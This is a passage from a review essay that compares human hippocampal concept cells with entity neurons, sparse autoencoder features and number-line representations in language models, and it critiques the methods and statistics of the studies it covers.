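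Responses to names were rare. The team tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person or thing and also to its name. A follow-up by the same group in 2009 added spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the follow-up's description of a neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Some researchers now require a response to the name in their definition. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) uses "concept cell" only for a unit that responds to exactly one picture and to the matching written name. Of the study's 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching name.

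One case from 2005 suggests that a unit's response depends on what the patient thinks a picture shows. A unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so this need not indicate poor selectivity. The buildings presumably look alike, since the patient confused them, so the unit could still have been responding to their appearance. But it also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower", which is hard to explain by the buildings' appearance.

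### Pronouns

The pronoun "he" can refer to anyone, while a name refers to the same person, at least within a short story. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, tested whether cells selective for a person also respond to a pronoun that refers to that person. They analysed 307 hippocampal units from 49 sessions. According to Dolan (2024), in *Concept cells and pronouns*, 22 patients performed the task. After a screening session with pictures of familiar people, each patient read a sentence introducing two characters, such as Shrek and Fiona going to a restaurant, and then one with a pronoun, such as "He ordered a drink." The patient then answered a question about who had acted.

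A cell that responded to "Shrek" responded again to "he" when "he" meant Shrek. In an example from Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People*, the characters are Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and the Shrek cell does not respond to "he". A detector for the word "Shrek" would respond to the pronoun in neither case, and a detector for the word "he" would respond in both.

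The response to the pronoun was also stronger when the patient went on to answer correctly. This links the cells to comprehension but doesn't show that they contribute to it, since lapses in attention might cause both weaker responses and wrong answers. When a sentence introduced two people of the same sex, making the pronoun ambiguous, patients tended to choose the person whose name had produced the stronger response at the start. The team could not tell whether this came from chance fluctuations in the cells or the patient's existing preference. In the unambiguous sentences, gender alone identified the person, so the study doesn't show what the cells do when a reader has to use the plot to work out who a pronoun refers to.

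### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

Discussions of concept cells often mention the "grandmother cell". *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told around 1969, about a neurosurgeon who deleted concepts from a patient's memory by removing the corresponding cells. In the strict version of the idea, each concept has a single cell that responds to nothing else, so removing that cell would remove the concept.

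A concept cell need not meet either condition. Many other cells may respond to Halle Berry, and the Halle Berry cell may respond to things the patient never saw in the session. Quian Quiroga and colleagues said they were not claiming that single neurons code uniquely for single things. They defined invariance as responding "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to one individual, landmark or object.

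A distributed code is the other extreme. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) defines a code as local if strong activity in one neuron is enough to show that a particular thing is present, and distributed if this takes several or many neurons. Concept cells seem to fall between the two. A few of them could identify a person among the hundred or so things in a session, but nobody knows whether they could do so among everything the patient knows.

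### How many cells per concept, and how many concepts per cell

The fact that researchers find concept cells at all is evidence against grandmother cells. Suppose that a region has N neurons and that each concept activates a fraction a of them. If a team records n neurons and shows s concepts, then

expected number of responses = n × s × a

If each concept had only one cell, the fraction of neurons responding to it, a, would be 1/N, where N is the total number of neurons. With an illustrative N of 100 million and the 2005 study's averages of 47 units and 94 screening pictures per session, we would expect about 0.00004 responses per session, or one in some 23,000 sessions. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues found dozens of invariant units in eight patients. Even one response per session would require a to be about 1 in 4,400, or roughly 23,000 neurons per concept.

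The same fraction, a, determines how many concepts the average cell responds to. If a person knows C concepts, there are a × N × C pairs of a concept and a neuron that responds to it, so the average neuron responds to a × C concepts. With a round figure of 20,000 concepts, 1 in 4,400 gives four or five per neuron. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) cites a 2006 analysis that put the fraction much higher, at 0.2% to 1%, which would give 40 to 200.

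Magyar and Collins fitted data on how many of about 100 stimuli each neuron responded to. In the hippocampus, a model in which every neuron responds to the same fraction of stimuli did not come close to fitting. A model with two groups fitted well, with 7% of neurons responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to only 0.1%. By these figures, the small group would make up about 40% of the neurons that respond to anything in a session with 100 stimuli, so published examples are a biased sample of the region. Even a neuron from the large group would respond to about 20 of 20,000 concepts. Checking this directly for one neuron would require showing the patient thousands of different things.

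These estimates may be too high for an average concept, because patients see many pictures of things they know well and concept cells favour familiar things. Multi-units also complicate the estimates. In the 2005 study, eight invariant units responded to two different subjects, but six of those were multi-units, so some of them may have been two neighbouring cells that each responded to one subject.

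### Lisa Kudrow and Brad Pitt

The Aniston cell itself fits the simple definition less well than its fame suggests. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, point out that it did not respond to the rest of the cast, so it can't have been a cell for *Friends*. They think such cells pick up associations from the patient's own experience. Another of their examples responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A third responded to pictures of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*

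Researchers could use this explanation for almost any failure of selectivity, because two famous people usually have some connection. A 2015 experiment described in the review provides better evidence, because the researchers created the association themselves. They paired a picture that a neuron responded to with one that it did not, and neurons began to respond to both.

A rival explanation, from a 2025 study of faces, is that some of the double responses reflect visual similarity, because the neurons respond to a region in a space of facial features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this study showed each picture only once and used a threshold of two standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about 2% of the time if baseline activity followed a bell curve. They also argue that the responses, at about 438 milliseconds, came too late to be part of visual perception, but a late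 response could still depend on visual features processed earlier. Quian Quiroga has a stake in this argument because he led the 2005 study.

The Aniston cell failed in the opposite way when it did not respond to pictures of Aniston and Brad Pitt together. Gorban and colleagues suggest that one person may outshine the other in perception. The cell's perfect score of 1.00 would have been lower if the 2005 analysis had counted these joint pictures as pictures of Aniston instead of as "other" pictures. So a concept cell's silence does not show that its concept is absent.

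Changing the story seems to matter much less. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) used two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% did so regardless of the story while patients were learning the stories, and 100% did during recall.

### Word meaning spread over many neurons

Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. They found that, unlike concept cells, single neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and that the pattern of activity across the whole population carried the meaning. Words that were farther apart in contextual models such as BERT tended to have patterns that were farther apart, but the relation was reversed for static word embeddings.

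Yan and Hayden report similar results from 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts. They sorted the activity into 13 patterns, each with its own set of preferred words. The preferred words were closer in meaning than random words in only one pattern, no closer in eight, and further apart in four. Each neuron's preferences also shifted from story to story, while the relations between words in the population partly stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (equal response to every word) to 1 (response to a single word), the neurons averaged 0.37, far below simulated concept cells.

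Magyar and Collins had warned years earlier that this type of measure can mislead, because a neuron may respond weakly to many stimuli and very strongly to a few, and the score may mostly reflect variation among the weak responses. Yan and Hayden also used GPT-2, an early language model, to predict each neuron's firing. Some of their evidence for multiple preferences comes from predicted responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. Their main results held when they used a different fitting method that favours sparse codes, so the choice of fitting method probably does not explain them.

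The two bodies of work do not directly contradict each other. In concept-cell studies, patients see pictures of familiar people and places one at a time, and researchers choose pictures that have already produced a response. Podcasts present thousands of words in quick succession, probably including few names that matter to the patient, so a Halle Berry cell might never be triggered. Yan and Hayden say that their results do not refute concept cells, which may lie at one end of a continuum. But the results make it hard to treat concept cells as the hippocampus's general way of representing meaning.

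Bilingual patients provide an especially relevant test for language models. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings from four people who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. Only a few percent of neurons responded alike to a word and its translation. Most had different preferences in the two languages, but words that evoked similar responses across the population in English also tended to do so in Spanish. This pattern remained when the team left out the few cross-language neurons, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*.

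### What a model neuron would have to show

A model neuron comparable to a concept cell should respond far more to one entity than to a large set of alternatives. The set should include similar entities as well as random ones, because a neuron that responds to sitcom actresses in general would look like a Jennifer Aniston neuron if the alternatives were mostly buildings and animals. Researchers can test a model neuron on tens of thousands of names, compared with about 100 people and things in a typical session with a human subject.

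The neuron should also respond to the entity in whatever form it appears. In a text-only model, researchers can test this with alternative names, descriptions such as "the actress who played Rachel in *Friends*", pronouns, and other languages, which rules out a neuron that only detects particular tokens. In humans, the evidence for this invariance is good across pictures and names, at least in the minority of cells that pass both tests, and the pronoun study extends it to context. The evidence for invariance across languages is poor. The bilingual recordings used ordinary words rather than the names of famous people, but they suggest that a model neuron that responded equally to an entity in English, Spanish and Chinese would be more invariant than most human hippocampal neurons.

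Finally, the neuron should play a role in behaviour. Silencing it should impair the model's ability to handle that entity but not others, and activating it should have the opposite effect. The human studies described above recorded from concept cells without silencing them, so their evidence for this role is correlational.

The patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga recount that he performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. They propose that concept cells link people, places and things into memories of events, while general knowledge depends mainly on other areas, especially the anterior temporal lobe. On that view, losing every Jennifer Aniston cell would not make someone forget who she is. If silencing an entity cell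 makes a model lose facts about a person, that cell has a causal role that nobody has shown for concept cells and that their discoverers assign mainly to a different part of the brain.

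## Neurons and directions for single concepts in language models

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) made an early comparison between concept cells and artificial neurons. It examined CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and OpenAI likened it to the Halle Berry cell. Goh and colleagues found no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, although a neuron for the series *Friends* responded to her. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. In April 2026, Yona and colleagues returned to single neurons and reported entity cells.

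The Spider-Man neuron responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and text, much as a concept cell does, but it also responds to ordinary spiders, so it isn't specific to one individual. Another CLIP neuron responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the team made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding "$$$" to the picture. This suggests that the neuron affects the classification, although text in a picture also changes the activity of many other neurons. CLIP could often tell when a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model represented the city as a direction or some more complicated pattern.

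### What a sparse autoencoder feature is

Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, are one way to find such directions. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream x halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder first computes the activation of each feature,

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and a decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, each in proportion to its activation:

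x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The training loss penalises both bad reconstructions and active features. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Its reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

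Researchers create features by training the autoencoder, and they choose the number of features in advance. A feature is therefore not part of the language model, although the formula for fᵢ looks like the formula for a neuron. A neuron adds its output to the residual stream, while a feature describes a pattern that many neurons and attention blocks may have produced together. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a 2025 survey, explains that models seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons by using combinations of neurons, an idea called superposition. This would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and why a feature may not match any single neuron.

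Templeton and colleagues checked whether their features matched neurons in the layers below. For 82% of a random sample of features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The online critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is remarkably high, because the best match in a simulation with random numbers did not reach 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, but a neuron can reach it without representing the same concept as the feature. For example, suppose a neuron responded to bridges in general, and one in eleven mentions of a bridge was a mention of the Golden Gate. If we treat both as simply on or off, that neuron would have a correlation of about 0.3 with a perfect Golden Gate feature.

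The Golden Gate feature is less selective than its name implies. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, which Anthropic reports include discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge. Weaker activations include other bridges and tourist attractions. Anthropic had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the feature's description. The critic points out that, by these ratings, the typical passage that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge, and estimates from the graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough to justify the name. A commenter replied that strong activations affect the model's output more than weak ones. Anthropic also released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with the feature fixed far above its normal range. This is good evidence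 that the feature can influence behaviour, but weak evidence of what it does at its usual levels.

Another problem is that the list of features depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss, and that a second autoencoder can break features down further. Paulo and Belrose found that their retrained autoencoders shared only 30% of their features, and that the shared ones tended to occur in similar contexts and have similar explanations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring, reporting that the features that reappear after retraining carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly respond to rare surface forms.

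### How Yona and colleagues found entity cells

Neurons, unlike features, do not change from one analysis to the next, because they are fixed parts of the model. Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database: 48 people, 82 locations, six organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For each entity they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Since a raw activation of 3 may be large for one neuron and ordinary for another, they compared each activation a with that neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 generic prompts:

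z = (a − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score,

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about the entity. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The neuron with the highest score in the whole model became the candidate entity cell.

A neuron's score rises with the strength of its response and falls if the response varies from prompt to prompt. The procedure's weakness is that it used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z-values of 20 and 24 has a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 242. A neuron with values of 5.0 and 5.1 responds much more weakly but scores 510, perhaps only because its two values happened to be close. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that having only two prompts can make the results for individual entities unstable.

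In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven models they tested, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers (layers 0 to 5). The two exceptions, in layers 22 and 27, were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The early location makes sense if the neurons help turn the tokens of a name into a representation of what the name refers to. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already studied how early MLP layers look up the tokens of an athlete's name and map them to a sport.

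### Suppressing and activating a single cell

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B relies on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor α, which they lowered from 1 (no change) to −3. They measured recall by the log-probability of correct answers, with unfamiliar names as a baseline. At α = −3, recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed, at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidate neurons, suppression substantially reduced recall about the neuron's own entity without making the model break down.

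This result shows that reversing a cell can block the model's access to the facts, but the model may have another route to them. Yona and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. However, at α = −3 the cell subtracts three times what it normally adds to the residual stream, which could cancel information about Obama that other neurons supplied. Setting α to 0 would remove only the cell's own contribution. The cell might also work through a more general signal of whether the model knows an entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports autoencoder directions for such a signal, and steering along them can make a model refuse questions about entities it knows. Reversing the Obama cell might similarly make the model treat "Obama" as an unfamiliar name.

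The injection experiment is harder to explain that way, because the model has to produce facts about a particular entity whose name it never sees. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of X, they set the model's internal state to an average over entities, and then set one neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is its average value and v its value for the chosen entity. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens.

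There were 262 questions, two for each of the 131 cells that had passed the ablation test. Given the real name, the model answered 109 of them correctly by this standard, and the main result covers only those. Activating the right cell recovered 69 of the 109 answers (63.3%). The average state alone recovered two (1.8%), as did activating a cell that belonged to another entity. Activating the top neuron alone worked nearly as often as activating several, for 41 of 79 entities compared with 42.

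These results are impressive, but the procedure made success easier in several ways. For each entity, the team tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 and kept the one that worked best, without testing it on other questions. Some of the chosen strengths may be far outside the cell's normal range. The average state also already marks X as an entity, so the cell only has to move it towards a particular one. And testing the first token may count simple word associations as correct answers, such as the one between Obama and "Michelle". These problems don't easily explain the gap between 63.3% and 1.8%, provided that α was tuned in the same way for the wrong cells, but they make 63.3% a poor estimate of how often one neuron would be enough under fixed conditions.

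### The same tests in other models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training, kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the ablation test. This shows that the cells survive instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence that two prompts were enough to find them, because a lucky match on those prompts could easily carry over to a model with nearly the same weights. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, only 42 entities both passed the ablation test and had a question that the model could answer when given the real name. For these, injecting the right cell did better than the controls, but less clearly and less consistently than in Qwen2.5-7B. The results from other developers' models were weaker still:

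| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Of those, passed injection | Same top neuron for variants of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | most variants |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

The injection counts allow up to five neurons per entity. OLMo-7B has the best injection rate in the table, but suppressing its cells also damaged recall for the control entity, so they may not be very selective. The top neurons in these four other families were spread more widely across the layers than in Qwen, and were generally deeper. The concentration in the first six layers and the evidence that a single neuron can control recall for many entities are therefore mostly findings about Qwen models.

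### The selective neurons in the audit

Wu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to one concept, and came to a much less favourable result. They measured selectivity by d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how far apart two sets of values are:

d′ = (mean for the concept − mean for everything else) / typical standard deviation within each set

If the activations for both sets of sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 6 means that a random sentence about the concept practically always produces a higher activation than a random other sentence, and a d′ of 2 means that it does so about 92% of the time. In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but only about 2 on held-out sentences. For several concepts, the held-out value was below the chance level that the team estimated with made-up "pseudo-concepts".

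Searching through hundreds of thousands of neurons will produce a large drop of this kind. If every activation were random noise and a researcher compared five sentences about a concept with ten others, the best of 450,000 neurons would have a d′ of about 4 on those sentences by chance, and about 0 on new ones. A held-out d′ of 2 is therefore a sign of real selectivity, though it is far from the near-perfect separation in the original data.

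Wu and colleagues then clamped the most selective neurons, holding each one's activation at a chosen value while the model ran. This degraded the output without introducing the concept. Adding the concept's direction to the residual stream did introduce it, as with the Paris story described earlier. They conclude that a neuron can indicate a concept well without being a good way to control it. They give no figures for the clamping experiment, so it is hard to know how much the result depended on the chosen value.

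The two studies differ at nearly every step, which may explain why one appears to find single neurons sufficient and the other does not. Yona and colleagues chose neurons that respond consistently at the end of a name, while Wu and colleagues chose neurons that separate whole groups of sentences, some of which describe the concept without naming it. Wu and colleagues' concepts also included objects, animals and abstractions such as freedom. The layers probably matter too. Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B lie near the bottom of the network, where later layers can still use their output to look up facts, while the audit's directions worked best about 80% of the way through the network.

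The tests also used different prompts and criteria for success. An injected entity cell acts on a placeholder that stands for a person or place in a question, and it succeeds if a fact about that entity becomes one of the five most likely answers. The audit's steering tests checked for words related to the concept after neutral prompts, which have no position where a city's name would normally appear. An early neuron for Paris might therefore do well in the first test and badly in the second.

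The studies' results also agree better where they used the same model. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B, and Yona and colleagues got injection to work there for only five of 40 entities. The strongest evidence for entity cells comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which the audit did not include. The studies therefore don't clearly conflict. A direct comparison would run both tests on the early entity cells and the audit's selective neurons in one model, with the strength chosen on separate examples.

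The choice of neuron may matter more than its depth. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) picked a neuron by its estimated contribution to the answer, rather than by how selectively it responded. The model had to name a state's capital when given another city in the state, for example "Austin" for Dallas. One neuron in layer 23 responded to phrases about state capitals, and scaling it by factors between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas") in most examples. So single neurons well above the early layers can have a strong effect, but this one serves a step that applies to every state, so it isn't comparable to a concept cell for Austin.

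### Neurons for traits, relations and everyday concepts

Several groups have used another rule, average precision, to select neurons. They rank all inputs by how strongly each one activates a neuron, and check how close to the top the inputs about the concept are. Average precision is 1 if those inputs all rank above the rest. The groups then usually take a large set of high-scoring neurons instead of the single best one.

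Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons selective for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They asked models which trait each of the 60 statements in a standard questionnaire measured, so the study concerns recognising traits in text, not the models' own personalities. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they pushed the 30% of neurons in one layer that were most selective for a trait to extreme values. For some traits, this made a linear probe classify the model's activations as the target trait in more than 80% of cases. The effect on the model's own answers was smaller, reaching about 50% at best, and required changing 30% of the neurons in the entire model. Changing a single layer had almost no effect on the answers.

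The effect on the probe is less informative than it looks, because Harada and Hamada chose neurons that separated the same 60 statements the probe had learned to separate. Changing those neurons' activations was therefore likely to change the probe's output. They also report that the sets of neurons for different traits overlap less than expected by chance. The selection rule probably explains part of this, since a neuron that ranks statements about one trait above all the others can't do the same for a second trait.

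Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, used better controls. They studied 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, in two Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each relation they selected 3,000 neurons, and then tested the model on 50 facts about entities that had played no part in the selection. Silencing the neurons reduced accuracy for most relations, while silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy almost never fell to zero, and it fell further when they silenced more neurons. (They use "neuron" in a wider sense that includes individual dimensions of an MLP block's output.)

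Different relations share some of these neurons. The sets for a person's occupation and a person's position in a sport had 297 neurons in common, whereas two random sets of 3,000 from the smaller model's roughly 836,000 candidates would share about 11. Silencing the neurons for one relation sometimes reduced performance on another that seemed only loosely related, and sometimes improved it.

Results are similar for everyday concepts such as "cat". In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared how neurons in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters responded to 400 generated sentences about each concept and 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They counted a neuron as an "expert" for a concept if it picked out that concept's sentences with an average precision above 0.5, where random ranking would give about 0.29. In the largest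 model, the overlap between two concepts' experts correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of how similar the concepts are. Agreement between people was only slightly higher, at 0.84. Of the experts that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" had in common, 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with 8% or less in two baselines.

The team's best correlation from single-word embeddings was only 0.25. But they took these embeddings from the model's final layer, where activations mainly serve to predict the next token, so this was not a comparison with static word embeddings. Sentences about cats also share a lot of vocabulary with sentences about dogs, so neurons that respond to particular words could produce much of the overlap. Whatever causes the overlap, the finding depends on concepts sharing neurons, which is nearly the opposite of what the entity-cell study looked for.

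*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) reports the largest sets of neurons, for patterns that recur across subjects, such as the tipping point. Silencing 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of those in Qwen3.8-27B, stopped the model from naming a pattern it had named before, though it could usually still name the subject. Silencing random neurons had no such effect. Nordfors does not disclose how he chose the neurons, and acknowledges that very few serve only one pattern or topic. One of the main examples also suggests that the silencing did broader damage. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model described a sensible passage about collapsing ecosystems as "Ecological Nonsense", which counted as a correct identification of the subject.

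### How close these come to concept cells

None of these large sets resembles a concept cell, because their members serve many concepts and have a clear effect only in large numbers. They are closer to the population codes that researchers have found for word meaning in the hippocampus. The Golden Gate feature responds to a single thing across languages and pictures, but it is a direction rather than a single neuron, and when it activates weakly, the input is usually about something else. Among single neurons, only the entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B come close to meeting the three criteria of selectivity, invariance and a role in behaviour.

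The evidence for their selectivity has gaps. The stability score compares an entity only with generic prompts, not with other entities, so a neuron that responded to every famous name could in principle have ranked first for all 200. That did not happen, since the published map contains 197 different neurons. Three neurons appear twice, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the team recorded activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond to the shared word rather than the entity. Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, so at least some cells depend on more than the last word.

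A stricter test would record the Obama cell's response to tens of thousands of other names, including other presidents. Such tests might well show that many cells respond to more than one entity. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, and a model trained on text from much of the web probably stores information about more people, places and works than that. If so, most entities can't have an early neuron of their own. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, and say that their clearest results apply to those.

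Most misspellings and alternative phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. The acronym and full name of the FBI also shared a top neuron, as did the name of Paris in several languages and scripts. By this measure, the Paris neuron is more consistent across languages than most neurons in the bilingual patients described earlier. But all of these variants are names. The pronoun "he" and a phrase such as "the 44th president" would be harder tests, because identifying the person requires the surrounding text or knowledge about presidents. A neuron in the first few layers may come too early to use that information. If so, it would not respond to a pronoun as human concept cells did, such as the cell for Shrek that responded when patients read "he".

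## The mental number line in people and in language models

A number gets much of its meaning from its place among other numbers, so researchers who study how language models represent numbers usually compare the activations for many numbers instead of looking for a neuron that responds to a single number. The human findings they have in mind come largely from a task in which people see two numbers and say which is larger.

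### What people do when they compare numbers

*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) describes three effects that psychologists have replicated many times in adults, children and other species. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart (the distance effect), so 1 against 9 takes less time than 1 against 2. At the same distance, they compare smaller numbers faster (the size effect), so 1 against 2 takes less time than 8 against 9. They also get faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller rises (the ratio effect).

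With written digits, people rarely get the answer wrong, so the effects mostly show up in their timing. When people have to judge at a glance which of two clouds has more dots, similar effects show up in their mistakes. Weber's law describes this kind of limit for many quantities, including brightness and weight:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest difference someone can reliably detect, and k is the Weber fraction. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can tell 100 from 120, and 1,000 from 1,200, but not 1,000 from 1,020.

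The usual explanation is a mental number line. If people place the two numbers on an internal line and compare their positions, points further apart should be easier to distinguish, which gives the distance effect. If the line is compressed towards its large end, 8 and 9 lie closer together than 1 and 2, which gives the size effect. If each position is the logarithm of the number, the gap between two numbers depends only on their ratio, which gives the ratio effect and Weber's law. For example, log 120 − log 100 and log 1,200 − log 1,000 both equal log 1.2.

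Behaviour alone does not prove that the line is logarithmic, because an evenly spaced line would predict much the same mistakes if the positions became less precise in proportion to the number. The scale also seems to depend on education. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which young children and people with little schooling spaced numbers logarithmically, while people with more schooling spaced them more evenly.

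### Ordered, compressed or logarithmic

A report of a number line in a language model may claim that the numbers are in order, that the scale is compressed, or that it is logarithmic. The distances between a few pairs of numbers show how these claims differ:

| Position of n | 1 to 2 | 8 to 9 | 10 to 20 | 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n (even spacing) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| √n | 0.41 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
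| log₁₀ n | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All three scales keep the numbers in order. The square root and logarithmic scales are both compressed, so 8 and 9 lie closer together than 1 and 2. Only the logarithmic scale places pairs of numbers with the same ratio the same distance apart.

The evidence from small numbers is strong for order and much weaker for the other two claims. Shah and colleagues tested six models of about 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2, on the numbers 1 to 9. Models have no reaction times comparable to a person's, so they assumed that two numbers would take longer to tell apart the more similar their activations were, as measured by cosine similarity. A straight line relating average similarity to numerical distance fitted very well, with a mean R² of 0.95. The fit for the size effect, which requires compression, had a mean R² of 0.84 for digits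 but only 0.52 to 0.60 for number words.

Shah and colleagues also arranged the nine numbers along a single line so that their spacing matched the similarities as closely as possible. The positions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the logarithms of the numbers, and the highest was 0.83, for GPT-2 with digits. But evenly spaced positions would correlate at 0.95 with those logarithms, so the measure barely distinguishes a logarithmic line from an even one, and most of the models were not close to either. The numbers 2 and 9 were especially far out of place.

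A later study, *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), used numbers in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". It found near-perfect distance and ratio effects in both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics. Among the numbers 1 to 9, pairs with a large ratio also tend to be far apart, so the two effects are not independent evidence. The size effect held across tasks in BERT. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared in sentences about a larger or next number, but not in those about a smaller or previous number. A fixed, compressed number line would produce the effect in all of these sentences.

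### A compression index, and the problem of length

AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the same structure over a much wider range. They gave six models prompts of the form "17=17, 998=998, 5=5, 101=" and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups such as 1–20, 81–120 and 981–1020, each centred on a value about ten times the previous one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most, and treated each number's position on it as its place on the model's number line.

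They scored order by the rank correlation between the positions and the numbers. For compression, they took the average position of each group and fitted the steps between successive groups:

step from group i to group i+1 ≈ α·βⁱ

The number β is their index. A value of 1 means that every tenfold increase moves the position by the same amount, which is what a logarithmic scale does. An evenly spaced scale would give a β of 10, and a β below 1 means that the scale is compressed even more than a logarithm. (One passage of the paper describes fitting the positions themselves, but the index has this meaning only if it describes the steps.)

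As a control, they repeated the procedure with random strings of letters whose lengths matched the tokenised numbers.

| Model | Order score, numbers | Index, numbers | Order score, letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
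| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 |

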